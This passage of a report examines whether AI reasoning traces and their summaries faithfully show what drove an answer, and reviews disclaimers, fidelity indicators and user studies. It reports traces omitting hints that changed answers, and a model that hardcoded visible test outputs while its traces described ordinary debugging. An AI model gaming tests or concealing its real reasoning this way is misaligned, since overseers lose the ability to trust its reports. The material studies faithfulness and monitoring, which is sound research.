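Suppose a summarizer keeps the hint in nine out of ten traces that mention it. With traces as faithful as those of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in Young's test, the panel would mention the hint in $0.899 \times 0.9$, or about 81%, of the cases where it changed the answer. With traces like those of Seed-1.6-Flash, that figure would be about 36%, and even a perfect summarizer would raise it only to 39.7%. The claim "preserves the key ideas" could then be true even though most panels left out the hint that changed the answer.

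Anthropic and Google imply a stronger claim than this one when they recommend summaries for checking how a model reached its conclusion. They imply that the summary matches the trace and that the trace reflects what produced the answer. None of the measurements above supports such a claim. Anthropic's post about the hint experiment concluded that "we can't always rely on what [models] tell us about their reasoning". OpenAI's published score for its summarizer measured safety rather than accuracy.

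### Why one general figure would mislead

A provider that ran all of these tests and wanted to print a single number would have to choose between very different results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses one measure of how often an answer needs a written step. General-purpose models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus scored below 18% on it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% on grade-school math. Hint tests give other numbers, which vary with the type of hint and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in the 2025 experiment, and 74.8% and 94.8% in two of Young's counts, although the prompts and the model version also differed.

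The number would also go out of date quickly. The configuration table in Anthropic's guide now covers 19 models, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A provider would have to repeat the tests for each new model, and probably each time it changed the summarizer's prompt.

There is a more basic problem with turning a hint test into a general rate. The test measures how often traces leave out an influence when there is one. To get the share of everyday accounts that are unfaithful in this way, one also has to know how often such influences occur:

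$$P(\text{influence omitted}) = P(\text{influence present}) \times P(\text{omitted} \mid \text{present}).$$

If traces omit 60% of such influences and 5% of everyday answers depend on one, then 3% of accounts are unfaithful. If half of everyday answers depend on one, then 30% of accounts are unfaithful. Outside an experiment, nobody has planted the influence, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

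Suppose a provider has solved all of this and knows that exactly 20% of its accounts are unfaithful. Someone who reads ten accounts a day will meet two unfaithful ones on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. But the reader can't tell from the 20% rate which accounts are unfaithful. If they trust all ten, they will believe about two unfaithful accounts, and if they doubt all ten, they will reject about eight faithful ones. Trusting each account "80%" doesn't help much either, because the answer about Paris either was short for the reason given or wasn't.

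Careful reading helps only if unfaithful accounts look different. Let $s$ be some feature of an account, such as a sensible tone. The probability that an account with this feature is unfaithful is

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid s) = \frac{0.2 \times P(s \mid \text{unfaithful})}{0.2 \times P(s \mid \text{unfaithful}) + 0.8 \times P(s \mid \text{faithful})}.$$

If 20% of accounts are bad, and 90% of both good and bad accounts sound sensible, the chance that a sensible-sounding account is bad is $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.2$, the same as for any account. To pick out the bad ones, the reader needs evidence that differs from one account to the next, which a fidelity indicator would have to supply.

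The average may not describe the accounts a particular reader sees. Suppose 2% of accounts are unfaithful for arithmetic and 38% for personal advice, and users ask for the two equally often. The overall rate is 20%, but the rate for someone who asks only for advice is 38%. Separate rates for different kinds of question would be more useful, as long as the provider kept them current.

An average helps someone who must make one decision about many accounts. A company deciding whether to keep reasoning summaries as its audit trail would learn a lot from a rate of 20%, and would probably choose to record something else as well.

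### Two draft notices

The evidence supports a notice like this one:

> Another model wrote this summary. It may leave out what decided the answer. In tests, the written reasoning of several AI models often left out information that had changed their answers. We don't know how often this happens in everyday use. We recommend checking important answers against another source.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both print the first sentence. Google doesn't name a separate writer, so it would have to confirm that there is one or leave the sentence out. The third sentence is based on the hint experiments and refers to "several AI models" because most of the published results concern other companies' systems or older versions. A provider that had tested its current model could give its own result instead, with the date and type of test. The notice is too long to sit under every answer, but the eight-word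 label could link to it for users who want to know what the label is based on. The notice could be accurate without changing how anyone uses the answers.

The evidence doesn't support this notice:

> This summary preserves the key ideas that led to the answer. Our summaries are 80% accurate.

The words "that led to the answer" turn a claim about the summarizer into a claim about what produced the answer, which the hint experiments give good reason to doubt. The 80% could refer to recall, precision or the faithfulness of the traces, and a user might easily think it means that 80% of the summary on the screen is correct.

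A provider could also err in the other direction, with a notice saying that the model makes up its reasoning after choosing an answer. That may be true of some answers, but as a general statement it conflicts with the cases where one sentence in the trace caused the model to leave Einstein off its lists.

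## Do standing disclaimers change how people rely on AI answers?

In January 2026, OpenAI's notice near the ChatGPT text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." This is a standing disclaimer, a fixed notice that appears with every answer. Research on other warnings gives little reason to expect it to have much effect, but experiments with AI answers are somewhat more encouraging, at least for people who have seen the notice only a few times.

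### A test with good and bad advice

People rely on AI appropriately if they follow its advice when it is right and their own judgment when it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested whether a disclaimer helps them do this by giving 400 people in the US four difficult questions. Two were logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two involved estimating from a photograph how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a glass jar. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy each time.

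The researchers prepared the advice beforehand so that they could control its quality. The advice included an answer and an explanation. On the reasoning questions, people were equally likely to get right or wrong advice. For each jar, there were five versions of the advice, with answers ranging from far too low to far too high.

A quarter of the participants got this advice unchanged. Another quarter got it with a one-sentence disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the chatbot might not know the whole context. The other two groups saw no disclaimer. One got advice with the uncertain words highlighted, and the other had to work out the recommended answer from the argument for it.

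If someone's first answer already matches the advice, their second answer can't show whether they relied on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson therefore counted only disagreements. In their abbreviations, P (positive) stands for a good decision and N (negative) for a bad one, while L means that the person relied on the language model and S that they relied on themselves:

- PL: the person switched to the advice and did better.
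- NS: the person kept their own answer, but the advice was better.
- PS: the person kept their own answer, and the advice wouldn't have helped.
- NL: the person switched to the advice and did no better, or did worse.

The researchers combined these counts into three measures:

$$\text{RLR} = \frac{PL}{PL + NS}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{PS}{PS + NL}, \qquad \text{ARR} = \frac{\text{RLR}}{1 - \text{RSR}}.$$

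RLR is the share of good advice that people followed, and RSR is the share of bad advice that they rejected. ARR, the appropriate reliance ratio, is RLR divided by the share of bad advice that they followed.

Suppose people disagree with the advice 20 times, and the advice is better than their own answer in 10 of those cases. They follow 7 of the 10 good pieces of advice and reject 6 of the 10 bad ones. RLR is then 0.7, RSR is 0.6, and the ratio is $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. If they had also followed 7 of the 10 bad pieces of advice, the ratio would be 1, and they would be no better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

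A high ratio can also come from ignoring most advice. If people follow 3 of the 10 good pieces and 1 of the 10 bad ones, the ratio rises to $0.3/0.1 = 3$, even though they make 12 good decisions instead of 13. RLR and RSR are therefore worth looking at separately too.

Estimates need one more step because people can move part of the way toward the advice. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

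Someone who first guesses 600, reads advice of 800 and settles on 700 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Bo, Wan and Anderson repeated their analysis with three definitions of following the advice: moving toward it at all, moving more than halfway, and moving nearly all the way.

### What one sentence changed

In each cell below, the first figure is for advice without the disclaimer and the second is for advice with it.

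| What counted as following the advice | Good advice followed (RLR) | Bad advice rejected (RSR) | Ratio (ARR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: switching to the recommended option | 66%, 71% | 44%, 56% | 1.17, 1.62 |
| Estimation: moving toward it at all | 91%, 91% | 15%, 22% | 1.07, 1.17 |
| Estimation: moving more than halfway | 80%, 74% | 39%, 47% | 1.32, 1.38 |
| Estimation: moving nearly all the way | 47%, 39% | 68%, 79% | 1.45, 1.91 |

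On the reasoning questions, people followed 56% of the bad advice without the disclaimer and 44% with it, and they followed at least as much of the good advice. The disclaimer raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04). The two other designs also led people to reject more bad advice, but people seemed to follow less of the good advice as well, and neither design raised the ratio significantly. On these questions, then, a fixed sentence did better than two more elaborate designs. In the jar task, none of the designs raised the ratio significantly.

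This complicates the pessimistic view of fixed notices, though I would not put it more strongly than that.

The researchers compared the ratio for each of the three interventions with the control group's, once on the reasoning task and once for each of the three definitions for the jars, making 12 comparisons. Even if no intervention had any effect, chance would produce 0.6 results this significant on average. Final scores on the reasoning questions didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Across all groups, people got 36% right alone and 46% after reading the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice whenever one of them was right.

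The benefit also depends on how often the advice is good. If $q$ is the share of disagreements in which the advice is better, the share of good decisions is

$$q \times \text{RLR} + (1 - q) \times \text{RSR}.$$

Under the strictest definition for the jars, moving nearly all the way to the advice, people make good decisions 57.5% of the time without the disclaimer and 59% with it when $q$ is 0.5. When $q$ is 0.9, the disclaimer makes decisions worse, lowering the share of good ones from about 49% to 43%. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better adviser, and the drop in how often they followed good advice may be due to chance. Still, a notice that makes people generally warier does more harm as models improve.

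The disclaimer had one more apparent benefit on the reasoning questions. Across all the groups, people's confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones. But the disclaimer group was the only one in which people who switched to the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that the effect may not last once people get used to the disclaimer, and they expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short interactions. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, far less often than the students in the app-store experiment saw their warnings. Participants also had to answer on their own first, which probably made them think harder than someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

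### A tutor that was often wrong

An earlier classroom experiment gives the result some support. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students in a university database course a tutor built on GPT-4, and 199 of them completed the assignment. For about half, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The wording varied a little because the researchers had the model write the reminder.

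The first question was hard, and the tutor often gave misleading help. Students answered alone and could then revise their answers after talking to it. Revising lowered scores (out of 1.0) by an average of 0.14 among students who didn't see the reminder and 0.05 among those who did. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminder also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully. The two groups' ratings of their trust in the tutor didn't differ significantly.

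The same experiment included a disclosure closer to the hidden instruction in the Paris example. Before using the tutor, some students had to spend at least 20 seconds on a page with the full instructions the researchers had given it. Others saw a short summary of its goals or an unrelated text. Students lost marks overall but became more confident in their answers. This misplaced confidence rose less among those who had seen the full instructions than among those who had read the unrelated text, but seeing the instructions didn't protect their marks.

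Some students didn't want to check answers at all. One asked for a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A disclaimer instead leaves the user responsible for finding the errors.

### Warnings that models no longer write

Chatbots have also added warnings to medical answers without a researcher's instruction, but they now do so much less often. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study in which Sonali Sharma and colleagues gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and other developers. They counted statements that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers to the health questions from 2022 models and 0.97% of those from 2025 models.

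The study didn't measure what patients did, and newer models make fewer medical mistakes, so the decline may have done little harm. But it leaves the fixed notice as the main warning for many users, and people probably stop noticing that sooner than a sentence inside an answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, suggests slowing this habituation by giving disclaimers different colors for different grades, which would require the provider to grade its answers.

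### Does admitting limits raise trust?

A disclaimer could also backfire if people take it as a sign that the AI is honest. Todkar (2026) suggests this in *The Transparency Trap*, but the evidence is very weak. It comes from open comments in a survey of 52 people, which found no significant effect of the disclaimer's placement.

Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, reports a much larger test, run with Joachim Kimmerle in August 2024. In it, 512 German-speaking adults read an article by GPT-4 about social media and mental health. Beforehand, some read a notice about the limits of language models, including their lack of real understanding. Others read a notice about the models' strengths, a notice about both strengths and limits, a neutral description, or nothing.

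The limits notice raised the source's credibility. When the byline named only an AI, the source's average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.66 with the notice and 5.25 without it. But the honesty explanation doesn't fit the other groups very well, because the notice about strengths also raised credibility, while the notice covering both strengths and limits left it at 5.24. None of the notices clearly changed how credible people found the article itself.

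By contrast, in an earlier experiment in the same series with 409 people in the US, a notice about the AI's limits made an AI author seem less credible than a neutral description did. The journal version of this research, *Always Check Important Information!*, concludes that disclaimers alone don't affect how people perceive AI output.

Many people didn't absorb the notices. In the first experiment of the series, Henestrosa and Kimmerle excluded 284 of 657 people for failing to identify what the notice had emphasized, although the question came right after it, so the results describe unusually attentive readers. The exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

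Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, better controlled what else people knew. They asked 418 adults in the UK to judge an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. In the introduction, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. That group's average trust in the predictions was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for people who had seen no example predictions.

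The two examples that the group saw along with the limits may explain most of this increase in trust. People who saw similar examples without the warning averaged about 0.71, which isn't significantly different from 0.73. The warning didn't lower trust, even though a check showed that people had noticed it.

Two other experiments found that disclaimers had no effect on trust. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. This changed neither their trust in the chatbot nor how credible they found its information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. In a 2024 experiment with 594 people, Metzger, Miller and colleagues found that telling people in advance about possible errors didn't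 affect their trust in a conversational agent, while an authoritative style increased it.

These results don't contradict the improvement on the law-school questions. The sunscreen chatbot's information was correct, so people who kept trusting it were right to do so. Only an experiment that includes wrong answers can show whether a disclaimer helps people reject them.

Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. The disclaimer in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment reduced reliance on bad advice without significantly lowering people's ratings of the advice's accuracy. People can also doubt an answer and still rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often pasted in whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even after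 hesitating over it. A disclaimer that only makes people hesitate wouldn't have helped them. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) cautions companies that a warning label doesn't prove users check answers before acting on them.

### Relying on an answer and believing its account

All of these experiments measured what people did with an AI's answers or how much they trusted the AI. None tested whether people correctly understood how the AI had reached an answer. Ventura and colleagues came closest, by asking participants to rate their own understanding of the system, which averaged about 5.6 out of 7.

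In the law-school experiment, the researchers decided in advance which option the advice would recommend, and the explanation supported that option. A participant could read the disclaimer, find the flaw in the argument and rightly reject the advice, while still believing that the explanation showed why ChatGPT had chosen its answer. This would count as a success (PS) under the measures, even though the participant would be wrong about where the advice came from.

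A disclaimer could also correct someone's belief about how the AI reached its answer without changing their reliance on that answer. A person who learns that a second model wrote the Paris summary, and that the summary may not show what decided the answer, still has good reason to accept that Paris is the capital of France. The reliance measures would show no benefit, and they would exclude the case if the person already knew the answer.

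A provider testing a notice on a reasoning display would therefore need to ask two questions. In the Paris example, it could ask users whether they would check the answer before using it and why they think the answer was so short.

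## Could an indicator show how far to trust each account?

A fidelity indicator is a mark or score that a provider attaches to a particular account to show how far users can trust it as a record. It might help users tell faithful accounts from unfaithful ones, which a standing disclaimer can't do. In the Paris example, it could be an orange dot beside the summary with the words "This summary may have missed the reason for the answer." The provider would have to score each account soon after the model produced it, and researchers have developed several methods that might do this.

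### Comparing a simple model with the original

One method comes from LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME explains a single prediction, such as a bank model's low score for a loan application, by building a simple surrogate model that behaves like the original near that case. It creates many altered versions of the application, runs them through the original and fits the surrogate to the results. The fidelity term measures how far the two still disagree:

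$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the original's score for an altered application $z$, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's score for a simplified description of it. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like the real application $x$. Suppose the original scores three altered applications 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20, the surrogate scores them 0.72, 0.55 and 0.50, and the weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. The sum is about 0.003, which is close to perfect agreement. The surrogate is badly wrong about the third application, but that error gets little weight because the application is so unlike the real one.

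This method needs only the original's inputs and outputs, though often thousands of them for each case. It also needs a surrogate that can compute a score, which a paragraph of text can't do. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a way to score text explanations. An evaluator reads an explanation of what an AI agent did and predicts what the agent will do in altered situations. The score is the share of correct predictions.

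The Paris summary attributes the short answer to the fact being well known, so an evaluator would predict a longer answer to an obscure question. But the developer's hidden instruction makes the model answer that question in one sentence too, so the prediction fails. Because the test compares the panel with the model's behavior, it can reveal errors in either the summary or the trace, but it can't show which is at fault. The score is also easy to misread. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* warns that a score such as 0.46 is useful for comparing methods but isn't the share of true statements in an explanation.

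### Comparing the summary with the trace

A provider that has both the trace and the summary can split the trace into steps and have another model mark whether the summary covers, contradicts or omits each one. If a trace has 40 steps and the summary covers 30, contradicts 2 and omits 8, its coverage is 75% and its contradiction rate is 5%. These figures measure only how faithful the summary is to the trace. Checking each account takes a few model calls.

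An account can score high on coverage, as on recall, and still omit the one step that matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that only about 1.8% of the steps in a small model's math solutions noticeably changed its chance of reaching its final answer.

### Changing the trace

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. In the earlier division example, the first remainder is 147. If someone changes it to 145 and the model continues from there, it will end at 1 instead of 21. If it still answers 21, either it wasn't using the written steps or it noticed the error and corrected it without saying so, and the test doesn't show which. A provider can also cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Tamera Lanham and colleagues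 tried both kinds of edit in 2023, and according to Nwadike and colleagues, they found that answers can stay the same despite substantial changes to the trace.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a more precise version that leaves the text as it is. The researchers let the model continue many times from just before a step and from just after it, and count how often it reaches its original answer:

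$$\text{importance of a step} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step}).$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point. That led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

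The researchers ran 50 continuations at every step. At that rate, scoring one account of a 300-step trace would take 15,000 continuations. A provider could test only a few steps instead, but it might miss the one that mattered.

These tests measure whether the trace affected the answer, not whether it mentions every cause. The same researchers gave a small reasoning model 100 moral questions, with and without a cue in the prompt suggesting an answer. At least one step affected the answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. A trace with no such step could still mention the cue. It would then pass a hint test, because it names what changed the answer, but the rerun test would flag it as having no effect on the answer. A provider has to decide whether its indicator should warn about unmentioned causes or about traces that didn't affect the answer.

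### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look at the route by which information gets from the prompt to the answer. In a faithful case it passes through the trace. If some of it goes straight from the prompt to the answer, the trace is incomplete. One way to detect this shortcut is to compare the model's answers when it can use both the prompt $P$ and the trace $T$ with its answers when it can use only the trace:

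$$D = \sum_{a} p(a \mid P, T)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid P, T)}{p(a \mid T)}.$$

Suppose a hint in the prompt points to answer B, while the trace supports answer D and doesn't mention the hint. With both the prompt and the trace, the model gives B a probability of 90% and D 10%. With the prompt blocked, it gives B 30% and D 70%, so $D$ is about 0.79. If the trace had mentioned the hint, and the model had given B 85% from the trace alone, $D$ would be about 0.01.

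A second measure uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each word. The larger the prompt's share of that sensitivity, the more likely it is that the model took a shortcut.

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two open-weight models, using only cases where a hint had changed the answer. One model's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and the other's in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models correctly, but a related measure, which blocks the trace instead of the prompt, reversed the order. The measure $D$ became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer, as it would be if asked for the capital of France. These comparisons used averages for whole models, so a measure that ranked the two correctly could still misjudge many individual accounts.

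$D$ would also miss a trace that leaves out the hint and argues for B on other grounds. Blocking the prompt would change little, because the trace leads to B by itself, so $D$ would stay low. Nwadike and colleagues cite work suggesting that unmentioned hints can act through the trace in this way. Such a trace may mislead readers more than any other, since its argument fits the answer.

| Method | Gap it measures | Access it needs | Cost for one account |
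|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behavior from the account | Both together | The model's responses to altered cases | One run and one prediction per case |
| Checking the summary against the trace | Summary and trace | Both texts | A few model calls |
| Cutting, editing or rerunning the trace | Trace and answer | The trace, and the ability to continue from it | From a few runs to thousands |
| Information flow | Trace and answer | The trace and the model's internals, or an open model as a rough stand-in | A few extra passes over the text |

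### Could a judge read the trace and score it?

Having a person or a model read each trace and decide which steps mattered would take much less compute than the reruns. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested whether models can do this by comparing their judgments with the rerun results. The researchers scored each judge from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the important steps above the others. Guessing would score about 0.02. Because the reruns only estimate each step's importance, even a perfect judge would score about 0.5 to 0.6.

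The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of a perfect judge's score. The researchers then trained critics, models that learn from the rerun results to predict which steps matter. The critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right one, where larger critics did hardly any better. An indicator would need to work on right answers too, because users mostly see those.

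The study used math solutions from a small model, and its judges were modest by current standards, so a leading model might judge better. The study didn't test human judges, but they would read the same words, and the two self-checks in the geometry problem look alike to anyone who hasn't rerun them. A person also couldn't get through several hundred steps while a user waits.

A judge is much better able to score summary fidelity, because it needs only the summary and the trace. Providers could probably add this indicator soonest. Its wording would have to be narrow, such as "This summary matches the model's written reasoning", because a perfect summary of an unfaithful trace would get the top score.

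### How often would the indicator be right?

Suppose one account in five is unfaithful, and an indicator catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the faithful ones. Of 1,000 accounts, 200 are unfaithful and the indicator flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 faithful accounts. That makes 240 flags, or 24% of all accounts, and two-thirds of them are right:

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 0.67.$$

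Of the 760 accounts without a flag, 40 are unfaithful, or about 5%. The flag therefore helps the reader. Without it, every account carries a 20% risk of being unfaithful. With it, the risk is 67% for flagged accounts and 5% for the rest.

The same indicator does much worse where unfaithful accounts are rare. If only one in fifty is unfaithful, as might be the case for arithmetic, the results are:

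| Per 1,000 accounts | One in five unfaithful | One in fifty unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 240 | 114 |
| Flags that are right | 160 (67%) | 16 (14%) |
| Unfaithful accounts without a flag | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

Users would soon learn to ignore an indicator that raised six false alarms for every correct flag, as many Chrome users did with the most common certificate warning. For arithmetic, a provider could raise the threshold and miss more unfaithful accounts, or show no flags at all.

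The 80% and 10% are invented. A provider could estimate the real figures by planting hints, but an indicator that works on planted hints might do worse on everyday influences.

### What people do with a signal about one answer

There appear to be no published experiments in which ordinary users saw a score for how well an account reflects the model's own process. The nearest evidence, on signals of uncertainty, is mixed. Highlighting uncertain words didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment, but hedged sentences have done better.

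In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some people, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw general hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were right.

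| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

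First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a significant improvement, although people with no AI got 74.2%. General hedges had no significant effect. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong. Hedging seems to have helped by making people check the answers. Some participants wrote that they searched the web or opened the links when the AI sounded unsure.

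A signal that does carry information could help more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read an AI's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent reasoning summary may have the same effect, and an indicator would have to overcome it.

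Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. People's estimates tracked the truth better in these cases, but they got no more multiple-choice questions right when they had to answer themselves. They could tell the AI was probably wrong, but most didn't know enough to find the right answer.

A provider that uses words for its levels would also have to test them, because phrases with similar meanings can lead people to rely on an answer at very different rates. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of the time after "I'm pretty certain it's".

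The closest test of a fidelity score is *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged whether an AI's answer about a photograph was right. They could read its explanation but couldn't see the photograph, much as a blind user would. To score an explanation's fidelity, the researchers had a model turn each visual detail into a yes-or-no question and check it against the image. A second score measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers. In one example, the AI said that a photograph showed noon and mentioned shadows suggesting that the sun was at its peak. That explanation scored 0.50 for fidelity.

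When people saw the two scores multiplied together, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The fidelity score alone reduced that kind of error by only about 2 to 4 points. So people can use a score for a single explanation. But this score measured whether the explanation matched the photograph, and an explanation could do that perfectly and still misreport why the AI chose its answer.

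Signals other than scores can also vary from one answer to the next. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, including one that gave points for and against the AI's answer. That kind helped most among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, and kept false trust lowest. For the same people, a summary of the reasoning trace was the most harmful explanation. These users probably have the most to gain from an indicator, since they know enough to check an answer if something prompts them to.

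### Credit for accounts without a flag

Flagging some accounts may make the others seem more trustworthy than they are. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people rated headlines without one as more accurate. According to MIT News, the two experiments included 6,739 Americans.

Users would be right to trust an unflagged account somewhat more, though. Fact-checkers can't get to every headline, so a headline without a warning may just not have been checked. An indicator could check every account, and in the first example 95% of the accounts without a flag are faithful, compared with 80% of all accounts. But users could still be misled if they treat 95% as certainty or can't tell an account that passed the check from one that was never checked.

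Kim and colleagues' results show little sign that hedging some AI answers makes people trust the unhedged ones too much. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the two groups that saw hedges were right 43.6% and 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only a hint that the effect may be weak for AI answers.

A positive label could also help. MIT News reports that the problem disappeared when true stories carried a "Verified" tag. A provider could mark accounts as flagged, checked with no problem found, or not checked. "Verified" would be a poor label for a reasoning panel because it would be false for about 5% of the accounts that carried it, and many users would think someone had verified the answer.

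### Reading fidelity as correctness

A study by He and colleagues directly supports this worry. They showed people the same numbers under the correct name, the name of the other score, or simply "AI confidence". The name hardly affected people's accuracy or their trust in wrong answers. A provider could therefore carefully label a score "fidelity", and users might still treat it as the chance that the answer is right.

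That mistake can make users trust an answer too little or too much. The Paris summary deserves a low score because it leaves out the hidden instruction, but the answer is still right. A model might also reason badly, reach a wrong answer and record every step accurately. Its account would then earn a high score, and users would trust the wrong answer more.

However, the participants' only task was to judge whether answers were right, so they had no other use for the number. The experiment can't show whether they would have kept the two ideas apart if also asked why the AI answered as it did. He and colleagues also tried replacing the scores with text that listed which details had checked out, which worked better than the number for fidelity. A reasoning panel could do the same with a sentence such as "The model's notes mention an instruction that this summary leaves out." Users would find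 it hard to mistake that sentence for a grade on the answer, and unlike a number, it also gives them the missing reason.

### Optimizing for the score

Once a score appears beside every account, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way they can. A summarizer could reach perfect precision by writing only "The model considered the question and then answered it," or raise its coverage by copying most of the trace. A model could learn to end every trace by firmly stating its answer, which would keep the information-flow measure $D$ low regardless of what had determined the answer.

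Jia and colleagues saw something similar in another experiment. They trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing visible tests. It soon passed nearly all of them, but its success on hidden tests leveled off at around 32%. Many of its programs just listed the expected outputs for the visible tests. After ordinary training, the traces almost never mentioned this trick and described routine debugging instead.

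One safeguard, suggested by their hidden tests, would be for an outside auditor to plant influences that the developer doesn't know about and check whether the indicator catches them. Reporting two scores that are hard to raise together would also make cheating harder, which is why *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* advises reading its faithfulness score together with a score for how informative the explanation is.

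Pressure to score well could also do some good if developers responded by changing the model. Jia and colleagues altered the training so that the model learned mainly through its trace, without rewarding it for a high score. The model still used the trick, but its traces disclosed it far more often, and its information-flow scores improved.

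## Does access to the raw reasoning settle the matter?

To rely on an indicator, users have to accept the provider's own scoring of each account. The provider could instead show the raw trace and let users judge the account themselves. In the Paris example, the user could search the trace for the developer's instruction to reply in one sentence, or for the thought about the city's charm described in the summary.

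### The case for access

Showing the raw trace removes the summarizer, which a label can only warn people about. The panel then displays the full text as written by the model that answered.

The raw text can also contain warnings that a summarizer might cut. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 worked out how many at bats a New York Yankees player had in 1977. The model first gave some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then later treated them as established without new evidence. A doctoral student who examined the trace noticed the change. A summary with only the final figures would have hidden the change.

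Auditors need the raw text even more than users do, because nobody can measure how faithful a summary is without it. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graduated access. Companies that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get auditable decision processes. The post called Anthropic's policy the most transparent because the company still showed full traces at the time. Anthropic has since stopped, which shows that an auditor who depends on a provider's goodwill can lose access with the next model.

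### Why providers withhold the traces

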